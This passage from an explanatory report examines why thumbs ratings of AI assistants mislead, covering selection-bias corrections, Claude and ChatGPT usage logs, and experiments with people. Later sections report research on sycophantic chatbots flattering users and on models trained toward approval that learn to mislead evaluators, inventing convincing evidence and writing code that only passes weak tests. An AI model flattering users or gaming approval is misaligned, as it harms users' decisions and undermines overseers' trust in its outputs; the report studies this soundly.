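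*Post-stratification*, also from survey research, divides the population into groups, calculates an average within each, and weights the groups by their true size. Suppose an assistant gives 8,000 answers about programming, 90% of them good, and 2,000 about contracts, 50% of them good. If users rate 1% of the programming answers and 6% of the contract answers, and within each topic are as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one, the company gets 132 thumbs-up and 68 thumbs-down, an up-share of 66%. Weighting the two topics by their share of all answers gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, which is the true share of good answers.

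The company can do this only if it knows the topic of unrated answers as well as rated ones. The method also fails if people who get bad answers about contracts rate more readily than people who get good ones, because the average within that group is then already wrong. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) applies raking, a related method, to voluntary software surveys. Raking makes the sample more like the user population in known characteristics, but it cannot correct for opinions that nobody recorded.

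### A correction designed for AI assistants

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two researchers at Cisco, tried to correct for differences between topics and between satisfied and dissatisfied users at the same time. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good, which about 62% of the answers received, and grouped the prompts by meaning into 18 clusters.

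They then simulated the users. In each cluster, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left a rating, and the share of dissatisfied users who did so was higher by a factor drawn at random between 1 and a chosen maximum. Every simulated rating matched the answer's quality label.

The correction is a two-stage Bayesian model. One stage estimates how often answers in each cluster get a rating, and the other estimates how often those ratings are positive. When a cluster has few ratings, the model pulls that cluster's estimates towards those of the other clusters. It then averages the estimates across clusters, weighting each cluster by its share of all answers. The most successful version also has separate rating rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. It starts with *priors*, or initial assumptions, that roughly 7% of satisfied users rate answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5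 times as likely to do so.

| Maximum κ in the simulation | Error of raw up-share | Error after weighting by cluster only | Error of model with priors on rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

Morandi and Viswanathan report in their abstract that the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points and the corrected estimate by 4 to 13. Their detailed results match the range for the corrected estimate but not the range for the raw average, which was off by only 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating. In that case the correction made the estimate much worse, because it adjusted for a bias that did not exist.

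When the maximum κ was 10, the four versions without informative priors missed the true value by 22 to 33 points. This is again the identification problem, in which several combinations of quality and rating habits fit the counts equally well and can be told apart only with outside knowledge. The model with informative priors estimated 55% in its main test, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Over 50 simulated repetitions, its intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically about 40 points wide, which makes them of little use to a team that wants to know whether last month's update helped.

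The test also favoured the priors, because Morandi and Viswanathan centred their prior for the rating rate of satisfied users on 7%, exactly the average rate in their simulator. A real company would need another source for its priors, and they propose that it estimate them from its dashboard by assuming that about half of all answers are good. In the running example, 0.8% of answers get a thumbs-up and 1% a thumbs-down, so their rule puts r₊ at 1.6% and κ at 1.25. These values imply that 50% of answers are good, but only because the rule assumed it, and the true share was 80%.

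Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the procedure is not circular, because their priors are wide enough to cover any plausible quality, which they take to be 30% to 70%. But they cite a real deployment with an estimated quality of 83%. In the running example, the true κ of 5 is more than two standard deviations from the centre of the prior, and the counts contain little information to correct the prior.

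The test was artificial in other ways. The researchers dropped the 49% of answers that the clustering program could not place in any group, so unusual requests are probably underrepresented. Nearly 17% of the remaining answers got a simulated rating in the main test, whereas the researchers say the usual rate for real products is 0.5% to 5%. The quality labels came from GPT-4, and Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that AI judges have biases, such as a preference for long answers.

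Even a perfect correction of this kind would recover only the ratings users would have given if they had all rated. The simulated thumbs matched the quality labels by construction, but real users, like the tenant, can approve of errors they don't notice. Finding out whether approval tracks correctness requires experiments with people.

### Using the silent conversations

Companies usually have the text of unrated conversations, and Chen and colleagues show how an AI model can use it to estimate how many of those users were satisfied. Suppose a model flags as failures 10% of conversations with a thumbs-up and 70% of those with a thumbs-down. If it flags 22% of unrated conversations, about 80% of those users were satisfied, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%.

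The model can make many mistakes, as long as it makes them equally often for raters and silent users with the same opinion. This assumption could fail if people who press thumbs-down also complain more openly in their messages, since the model would then miss more of the silent users' dissatisfaction. The assumption can't be tested on the ratings alone, so Chen and colleagues also calculate how much the range widens if it is only roughly true. In tests on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data, the AI readings narrowed the range of possible averages by about 89%.

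A company can instead have people check a small random sample of answers. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines such a sample with a large number of AI judgements. Suppose an AI judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. On 300 of them chosen at random, it approves 86% and human reviewers approve 79%. The judge therefore overestimates approval by about seven points, and the corrected estimate is 78%. Thumbs ratings can't simply replace the reviewers' ratings, because the method's error margins are invalid when the human ratings are a biased sample, as *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out. Reviewers also need permission to read the conversations, and their approval may differ from the user's.

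### Asking a random sample of users

The most direct remedy is to choose answers at random and ask their users for a rating. If 400 people respond and 80% are satisfied, the margin of error is about four percentage points. That estimate is less precise than the up-share from 180,000 voluntary ratings, but it measures satisfaction across all answers, not just those that users chose to rate. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such ratings are scarce because they are costly to collect, so researchers on recommender systems use them to correct larger, biased collections.

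Some of the people asked will not respond. If the company had to ask 500 users to get those 400 responses, the satisfied share among all 500 could be anywhere from 64% to 84%. That is still far narrower than 0.8% to 99%, but the range widens as the response rate falls. In a trial of an AI assistant for doctors, *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports that the 16 of 29 participants who answered gave a score of 81 on a scale from −100 to 100 that measures willingness to recommend a product. The score falls to 45 if the other 13 are assumed to be lukewarm and to 0 if they are assumed to be unhappy.

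The request for a rating can also affect the rating. Bertram, Hollender and colleagues (2025) warn in *From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, a guide from SAP, that automatic requests often annoy people, who may give a bad rating out of anger at the interruption. Asking each person rarely, and with a single question, should reduce this.

A company can also use an occasional random sample to convert its daily button counts into estimates of satisfaction. If 80% of answers in the sample are good, but users give 80 thumbs-up for every 100 thumbs-down through the buttons, κ must be 5, and the company can apply that value to later counts. The conversion holds only while rating habits stay the same, so the company would need a new sample after changing the model or redesigning the buttons.

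## Usage logs: what rated conversations look like

A usage log is a company's record of real conversations with its product. It shows how people rate answers when no researcher has recruited or paid them. But it contains only the answers the assistant gave, so it cannot show how the same users would have rated different ones.

### Four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, uses 563,612 rated conversations with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 to study changes over time. The researchers chose rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. They drew nearly 43,000 from each full month, so readers can't tell from the sample size how many ratings users gave.

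| Month | Up-share | Month | Up-share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.4% | June 2025 | 82.3% |
| December 2024 | 72.8% | July 2025 | 83.7% |
| January 2025 | 77.1% | August 2025 | 83.5% |
| February 2025 | 79.4% | September 2025 | 81.2% |
| March 2025 | 80.8% | October 2025 | 83.7% |
| April 2025 | 81.7% | November 2025 (part) | 83.6% |

Over the whole period, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. Users gave 3.1 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down in October 2024 and 5.1 a year later. The margin of error for a full month's thumbs-up share is about 0.4 percentage points, so neither the rise over the year nor the dip in September 2025 is likely to be due to chance.

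Most ratings of Claude are not complaints, despite the common claim that unhappy users dominate feedback ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan built a mild version of that claim into their correction. Dissatisfied users could still be more likely to rate than satisfied ones, but we can't tell from the counts alone, which don't measure how good the answers are or how readily each group rates.

### Rating rates in other products

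In *Reading Between the Lines*, 372 Google programmers used Cider Chat for nine weeks in spring 2025 and rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, so the rate per conversation was 2%. The 2% is the figure to compare with the 6% that Hong and Potteiger found for customer-service sessions. Both are far above the reaction rate of about 0.1% that Meta has reported.

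People give feedback much more often when someone asks them to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial of an assistant for clinical genomics in which researchers asked participants to submit feedback after every completed analysis. The researchers received 96 submissions for 111 conversations, and individual participants' submission rates ranged from 66.7% to 100%. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations, so they could not tell whether participants had forgotten or skipped the missing feedback or whether those conversations fell outside the study. The participants were a few volunteers following a procedure, whereas ordinary users have not agreed to give feedback.

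Students on a programming course were much less approving than Claude's users. They could mark each AI-written comment on their assignments Good or Poor. According to *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), they rated very few comments, giving 14 Good votes and 31 Poor votes.

| Product | Source | How often users gave feedback | Up-share |
|---|---|---|---|
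| Claude | *Who's in Charge?* | Not reported | 79.8% |
| Cider Chat | *Reading Between the Lines* | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations | Not reported |
| Customer service | Hong and Potteiger | 6% of sessions | None (scale of 1 to 5) |
| Programming course | *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* | "Very few" comments | 31% |
| Clinical genomics | *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* | 86 submissions per 100 conversations, on request | Not reported |

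Unlike most users of an assistant, the students had automatic tests that showed whether their program worked. Among the comments rated Poor, the researchers found 12 in which the assistant had criticised code that matched the course's own examples, and seven in which it had found nothing wrong although the tests were failing. The tests let students see this second kind of failure at once. Students who got comments rated Good finished in far fewer attempts and much less time. Good comments may have helped them, or people may approve of whatever they read just before an easy success. The study had 45 votes, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

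### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and his co-authors studied whether conversations with an assistant can leave people less able to run their own lives, and looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation has *reality distortion potential* when it could give the user a false picture of the world, for instance if the assistant confirms their suspicion that a neighbour is spying on them. It has *value judgment distortion potential* when the user leaves a moral judgement to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person. It has *action distortion potential* when the user leaves a personal decision to the assistant, for example by having it script every message to a partner.

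Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of risk. In a check against human labels, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the grades fell within one level of the human grade. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation that people grade as mild and the model grades as moderate counts as agreement, even though moderate is the level at which the researchers flagged a conversation.

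Conversations flagged for each of the three kinds of risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the 79.8% baseline. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share was above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they appeared to have acted on distorted advice or taken on distorted values.

The last two results are partly due to how the researchers identified such cases. The classifier identified distorted actions by signs that users regretted them and connected them to the assistant's influence. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude drafted is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied people. So users do rate conversations lower once they have noticed harm, but the false-belief cases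 suggest that they don't when they haven't noticed it.

The reason users approved of the flagged conversations is less clear. Suppose a woman asks whether her partner is manipulating her, Claude says he plainly is, and she presses thumbs-up. She may have liked the verdict, or she may have liked being taken seriously and would have been just as happy with an answer that offered other explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ratings of such alternatives. They argue only that if users noticed the risk and disliked it, the ratings should be lower. This is a fair inference, but it supports only the conclusion that users don't rate these answers lower, not that they prefer them.

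Conversation topic is one possible confounder, because people who ask about relationships might rate generously whatever the assistant says. The researchers looked at each topic separately and found consistent patterns in all of them, but two other problems remain.

Users rate a single answer, but the classifier also read all the earlier turns, and the researchers treated the rating as applying to the whole conversation. The classifier could flag a conversation because of Claude's fifth reply when the user was approving of the twentieth. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a score for a whole conversation cannot show which turn pleased or annoyed the user.

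The other problem is that flagged conversations became more common during the year, while the up-share of all conversations also rose. The researchers compared flagged conversations with a single baseline for the whole period, which favors the flagged ones because more of them come from later months, when the up-share was higher. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same month, their up-share would be 80.7%, about a percentage point above the baseline. A comparison within each month would remove this effect.

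One part of the study does compare alternative answers to the same request, but a model rather than users chose between them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into a distorting reply, and the researchers selected the 360 most likely to succeed. For each, they generated 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of distorting replies it picked did not change substantially as the sets grew, so it was roughly neutral towards them, whereas users' raw ratings were favourable. The researchers warn that the model they used to grade the replies was inconsistent, so the true effect could differ somewhat from the measurement.

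### When the mix of ratings changes

The share of rated conversations that the classifier flagged rose over the year, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers do not conclude from this that Claude's advice got worse, because the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. They press thumbs-down in 400 of them because Claude's code does not run, and thumbs-up in the other 600, of which 50 contain advice that the classifier flags. Then a better model halves the coding failures, which removes 200 of the thumbs-down ratings. The flagged conversations rise from 5% to 6.25% of all rated conversations (50 of 800), although users get as much questionable advice as before. The share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 60% to 75%. In this case it rises because answers improved, but it would have risen just as much if half of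 the users whose code failed had switched to another tool.

Software development made up a falling share of rated Claude conversations, while personal topics such as mental health and relationships made up a growing one. But the classifier also flagged a larger share of conversations within the personal topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase in flagged conversations. That increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, although it continued gradually for months. A change caused by the models alone should have been sudden. Signs of distress also became more common among users who left ratings. The data are consistent with either people becoming more willing to confide in Claude or distressed people starting to rate more.

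The researchers also classified a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of these, compared with about 1% of rated conversations in August. The researchers caution against comparing such levels directly, and the samples come from different months, but a roughly twentyfold difference suggests that the conversations people rate are not typical.

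Correlations between trends are even less informative. For each topic, the researchers compared its monthly share of rated conversations with the monthly rate of flagged ones, reasoning that a topic might become more popular if users like what they get. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But each topic had only about 14 monthly points, and any two series that rise steadily over 14 months will correlate strongly. The researchers point out that a positive correlation could arise even if users disliked the flagged content in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in some topics than in others.

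The share of ratings that are thumbs-up can also rise because dissatisfied people leave. At Google, programmers whose messages to Cider Chat were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use it in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and programmers may stop using a tool for many reasons. But unhappy users who leave no longer give thumbs-down, so over a year even a small effect could raise the thumbs-up share without any improvement in the answers.

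### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Since so few people press the buttons, companies also look for implicit feedback in what users write next. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this for about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They picked one message at random from each conversation and gave it to GPT-5 with the ten messages before it and the two after it. GPT-5 labelled the interaction Good or Bad if the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and Unknown otherwise. No person read the conversations. The sample excluded business accounts, people who had opted out of training, and deleted conversations.

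Excluding unknowns, the share of good interactions rose from about 75% in late 2024 to just over 80% in July 2025. The share of Claude's ratings that were thumbs-up was similar in both periods, although the two measures work differently and the products have different users.

Satisfaction varied widely by topic. The ratio of good to bad labels was more than 7 for what the researchers call self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role play. It was 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly making and analysing images. The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, scored substantially higher than "Doing" messages, which request a product such as an email or a piece of code. Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier's labels with users' thumbs ratings, which were also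 more positive for Asking.

One explanation is that ChatGPT is worse at making images and code than at giving advice. Another is that users can see what is wrong with an image or a program but often cannot tell whether advice is sound, and that small talk involves no task for ChatGPT to fail. The second explanation would also fit the programming students, who had tests and mostly voted Poor, and the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and gave approving ratings. These comparisons involve different people making different requests, so they cannot establish whether either explanation is correct.

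A user's next message can also be hard to interpret. To show why their classifiers need earlier messages, Chatterji and colleagues invented a user who asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". The user may have liked the first three or found none suitable, and a reader can't tell which, even with the earlier messages.

People who label such exchanges have the same difficulty. The researchers tested their classifiers on conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors agreed to share them. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the paper's methods, human labellers read 149 of these conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 on the topic of a conversation and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. Their quality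 labels are therefore a weak standard for testing a classifier. If the classifier's errors are random, they make interaction quality look more similar across topics than it is. If it counts a friendly tone as satisfaction, small talk will score well however good or bad the answers are. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave GPT-5 for this task, so outsiders cannot check for that.

The Google researchers got much better agreement, 0.72, when two of them labelled programmers' messages as positive, neutral or negative. Their task was easier because they judged the tone of each message in its context and had sampled 50 messages from each category, which made clear cases more common than in ordinary use. Their automatic method, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, matched the final human label 75% of the time.

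At Google, unlike at ChatGPT, negative messages were more common than positive ones, appearing in about 7% of all turns compared with only 1%. The researchers suggest this is because programmers have to write again to get a bad answer corrected but don't need to comment on a good one. OpenAI's classifier may also count more kinds of message as satisfied, or ChatGPT's users may comment more often when they are pleased. A company comparing its ratio with a competitor's would learn little unless both defined positive and negative messages the same way.

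Programmers mostly rated different exchanges from the ones they followed with a clearly positive or negative message. Of the roughly 200 turns they rated, only 32 also had such a follow-up. In those 32, the tone of the message and the thumbs rating tended to agree, with an association of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods also miss people who leave without rating or replying. In a third of Cider Chat conversations, the programmer sent a single message, and the log doesn't show whether they got what they needed or gave up.

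An AI judge has even less information when it has to predict satisfaction from the answer alone. Wang and colleagues used conversations in which 90 people had scored each of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5 while planning meals, gifts or trips, or learning a skill. Scores from general-purpose AI judges correlated only weakly with the users' own, at 0.13 to 0.21. A method that reused scores from the same person's earlier conversations reached 0.33, and a judge with a summary of that person's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36. Much of a score therefore depends on who gives it, since some people are strict and others generous. If strict users stop rating, the share of thumbs-up ratings rises even when the answers stay the same. Anthropic unlinks ratings from user IDs before using them, which makes such a change hard to detect in the Claude data.

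## Experiments with people: what earns approval

Researchers can test whether people would like a more critical reply as much as a flattering one by choosing the replies themselves and assigning them at random.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophantic replies about personal quarrels with 2,405 participants in the United States. About 1,600 imagined being in one of four disputes, based on posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. Another 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

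Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and said they were more likely to come back to it. But after discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot, people felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

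Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made reconciliation less likely. Whether that advice was also worse depends on who was at fault. The forum's verdict is a reasonably good guide to fault in the imagined disputes, but in the real conflicts some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

The effect of such a difference on thumbs ratings is hard to estimate. In the live chats, the gap in rated quality was 0.46 points. Suppose that scores for the critical chatbot average 5 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. If people press thumbs-up for a score of 5 or more, that gap raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 63% to 74%. If they press it for a score of 4 or more, the share rises from 84% to 90%. These estimates also assume that everyone rates, as they did in the experiment.

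Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Their ratings show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, but a tactful reply that took no side might have done just as well. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected if all three were equally popular. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

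But more flattery does not always earn more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of a chatbot, one objective, one ordinary and two sycophantic. Participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect on average and the most sycophantic one 4.47, but their ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. Perhaps ordinary assistants already flatter people about as much as people want. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

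Whether people notice sycophancy seems to depend on how researchers ask. In a news report on the work by Cheng and colleagues, Stanford (2026) concludes that users could not tell when an assistant was too agreeable, partly because it flattered them in neutral, academic language. For example, when someone asked whether it was wrong to have told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. But in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters answered direct questions about sycophancy, and their scores for highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots were 2.3 standard deviations apart, a very large difference. The researchers had built those chatbots to differ, so the flattery may have been easier to spot. Still, a company might learn more by asking users whether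 the assistant agreed with them too readily than by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Factual errors are easier to study than bad advice because researchers can check them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers to judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, nearly all written by AI models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 for how happy they would be with it as a user. Another group marked which of ten types of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though other people had spotted them.

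The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

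Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors in those answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their percentages are rough, and cautious answers were shorter and had fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the gap between the two groups is too wide for chance to explain easily. The crowdworkers also had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, which people using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons don't get.

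Assertive answers got higher scores for quality as well, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because good answers sound confident. Cautious answers scored worst, but the instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and people disliked refusals most.

### Training a model to win approval

If people miss errors in confident answers, a model that learns from their approval could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of models before and after training. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers were shown a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen correctly. In a programming task, ten students had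 ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators rated their confidence that the answer or program was correct in steps from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. This measure is similar to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, although the evaluators judged only correctness and were paid more for being right.

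Training used stand-ins for human approval. For reading, these were two reward models, one general and one specific to the task. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
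| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the students' tests.

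Later work casts doubt on how much of this was due to training on approval. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the reading passages so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model could learn only to sound right. They reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and switching to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the other changes must have mattered too.

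They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products. They dispute the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported and how realistic the training was.

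This criticism does not affect the approval rates from before training. Readers approved 41 to 47% of the wrong answers, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so three minutes with a long passage barely helped them catch errors. A user who skims a summary of a long document is in much the same position, unless they already know what the document says.

### Would the same answer get the same rating again?

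A rating can also be unreliable because the person giving it has no settled opinion. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of human judgement on the same answers from a small language model. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7, and separately picked the better of two answers or called them equal. The two methods gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs.

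Most of these disagreements involved ties. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, though that is about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner. Different people using the same method disagree about as much. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between annotators, giving half credit when only one annotator called a tie. The same scoring gives 63% agreement between their two methods. Much of the inconsistency may therefore be ordinary disagreement about answers of similar quality.

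Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have lost most of this information. About 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint, so if people had given those a thumbs-up, most pairs would have tied with two thumbs-up.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many ratings used in RLHF do not reflect genuine preferences, and they sort ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A *constructed preference* is an opinion formed on the spot, which may change with what the rater happens to notice. A *measurement artifact* results from a failure in the rating task, such as the rater not reading the answer. A *genuine preference* is a view the rater actually holds, which should stay fairly stable when they rate the same thing again or see it reworded.

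They searched PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with scores from 1 to 100, for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

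The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores had changed, which excludes every stable rating and all lasting disagreement between people, so the percentages do not mean that only 2% of all ratings are genuine. The researchers propose dividing the variation in ratings into a part due to preferences and a part due to measurement, but these cases cannot provide that division. The classification also relied on the content of the exchange. A greeting counts as something nobody has a real opinion about, so it is unsurprising that unstable ratings of greetings were classified as non-attitudes.

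It is also unclear how common such changes are. Ghafouri and colleagues report differences of 15 points or more in 20% of near-identical pairs in their main analysis, but in 55% in a check on a much larger set. In a second dataset, people scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, and 16.7% of the scores for pairs with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so averaging many ratings does not simply cancel out the inconsistency.

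Some of these problems should affect thumbs ratings less. If the dividing line is 50, scores of 87 and 54 both become a thumbs-up. Users can also ignore the buttons, whereas an annotator has to score even a greeting. People without an opinion therefore probably make up a smaller share of those who rate, although this adds to selection bias.

Repeating a question cannot show whether people mean different things by their ratings. Two people may both rate consistently even if one calls an answer helpful because it is informative and the other because it is comforting.

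### What a user can judge on reading

Most of these experiments used paid participants, many of whom did not know, as a user would, what the answer was for. If the tenant wants to know only whether she can keep a dog, an annotator might admire a clear summary of her rental agreement that leaves out pets, but the tenant would see at once that it was no use to her. Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation between AI judges' scores and users' own, which also suggests that outsiders miss something, though human annotators might do better than an AI judge. There still seems to be no direct test in which users and outside annotators rate the same answers and researchers check which group better predicted how things turned out.

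People are also good at judging some qualities. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues agreed closely about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about factual errors (0.64). When the researchers substituted an answer to a different prompt, people scored it below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgement of the answers' other qualities.

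*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice if the AI had justified it badly. This tendency gives users some protection against poor arguments, but less against bad conclusions that are argued persuasively.

The table sorts the main qualities of an answer by when a user can judge them. The grouping is inferred from these experiments, none of which tested all the qualities together.

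| Quality | When a user can judge it |
|---|---|
| Refusal, relevance, length and format | On reading |
| Tone, clarity and whether the user feels understood | On reading |
| Fit with the user's purpose | Usually on reading, sometimes only on use |
| Faithfulness to a source document | After checking the document |
| Whether a program works | After running it, and only for the cases tested |
| Accuracy on an unfamiliar subject | With expertise or a reliable outside source |
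| Whether personal advice was good | Later, if at all |

Whether users can judge a quality of a response as they read it depends partly on what they already know. A tenant who knows her rental agreement well, for example, can judge whether a summary is faithful to it as she reads.

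## Revision experiments: why a rating without location or context is hard to act on

Suppose the tenant knows her rental agreement well, spots the wrong notice period and presses thumbs-down. Her rating is honest and correct, but an engineer may still be unable to act on it if the record doesn't show where the error is or the context of the response she rated.

These gaps need different remedies. If the record includes the agreement but not the location, the engineer can still find the sentence the tenant objected to, but it takes longer. If the agreement is missing, the engineer can't tell what went wrong, even if the tenant highlighted the sentence about notice. The assistant may have misread the clause or read an old version of the agreement. Or the tenant may have misremembered, in which case there is nothing to fix.

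### How much one thumb can tell an engineer

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a response makes ten claims and exactly one is wrong, identifying the wrong one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Four yes-or-no questions are always enough, starting with whether the error is among the first five claims.

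A thumbs rating answers only one question, and it is always about the whole answer. If a quarter of ratings are negative, each rating carries at most

0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) + 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Even these 0.81 bits provide none of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the wrong claim. They only indicate whether the answer has a fault, since a thumbs-down looks the same whichever claim is wrong.

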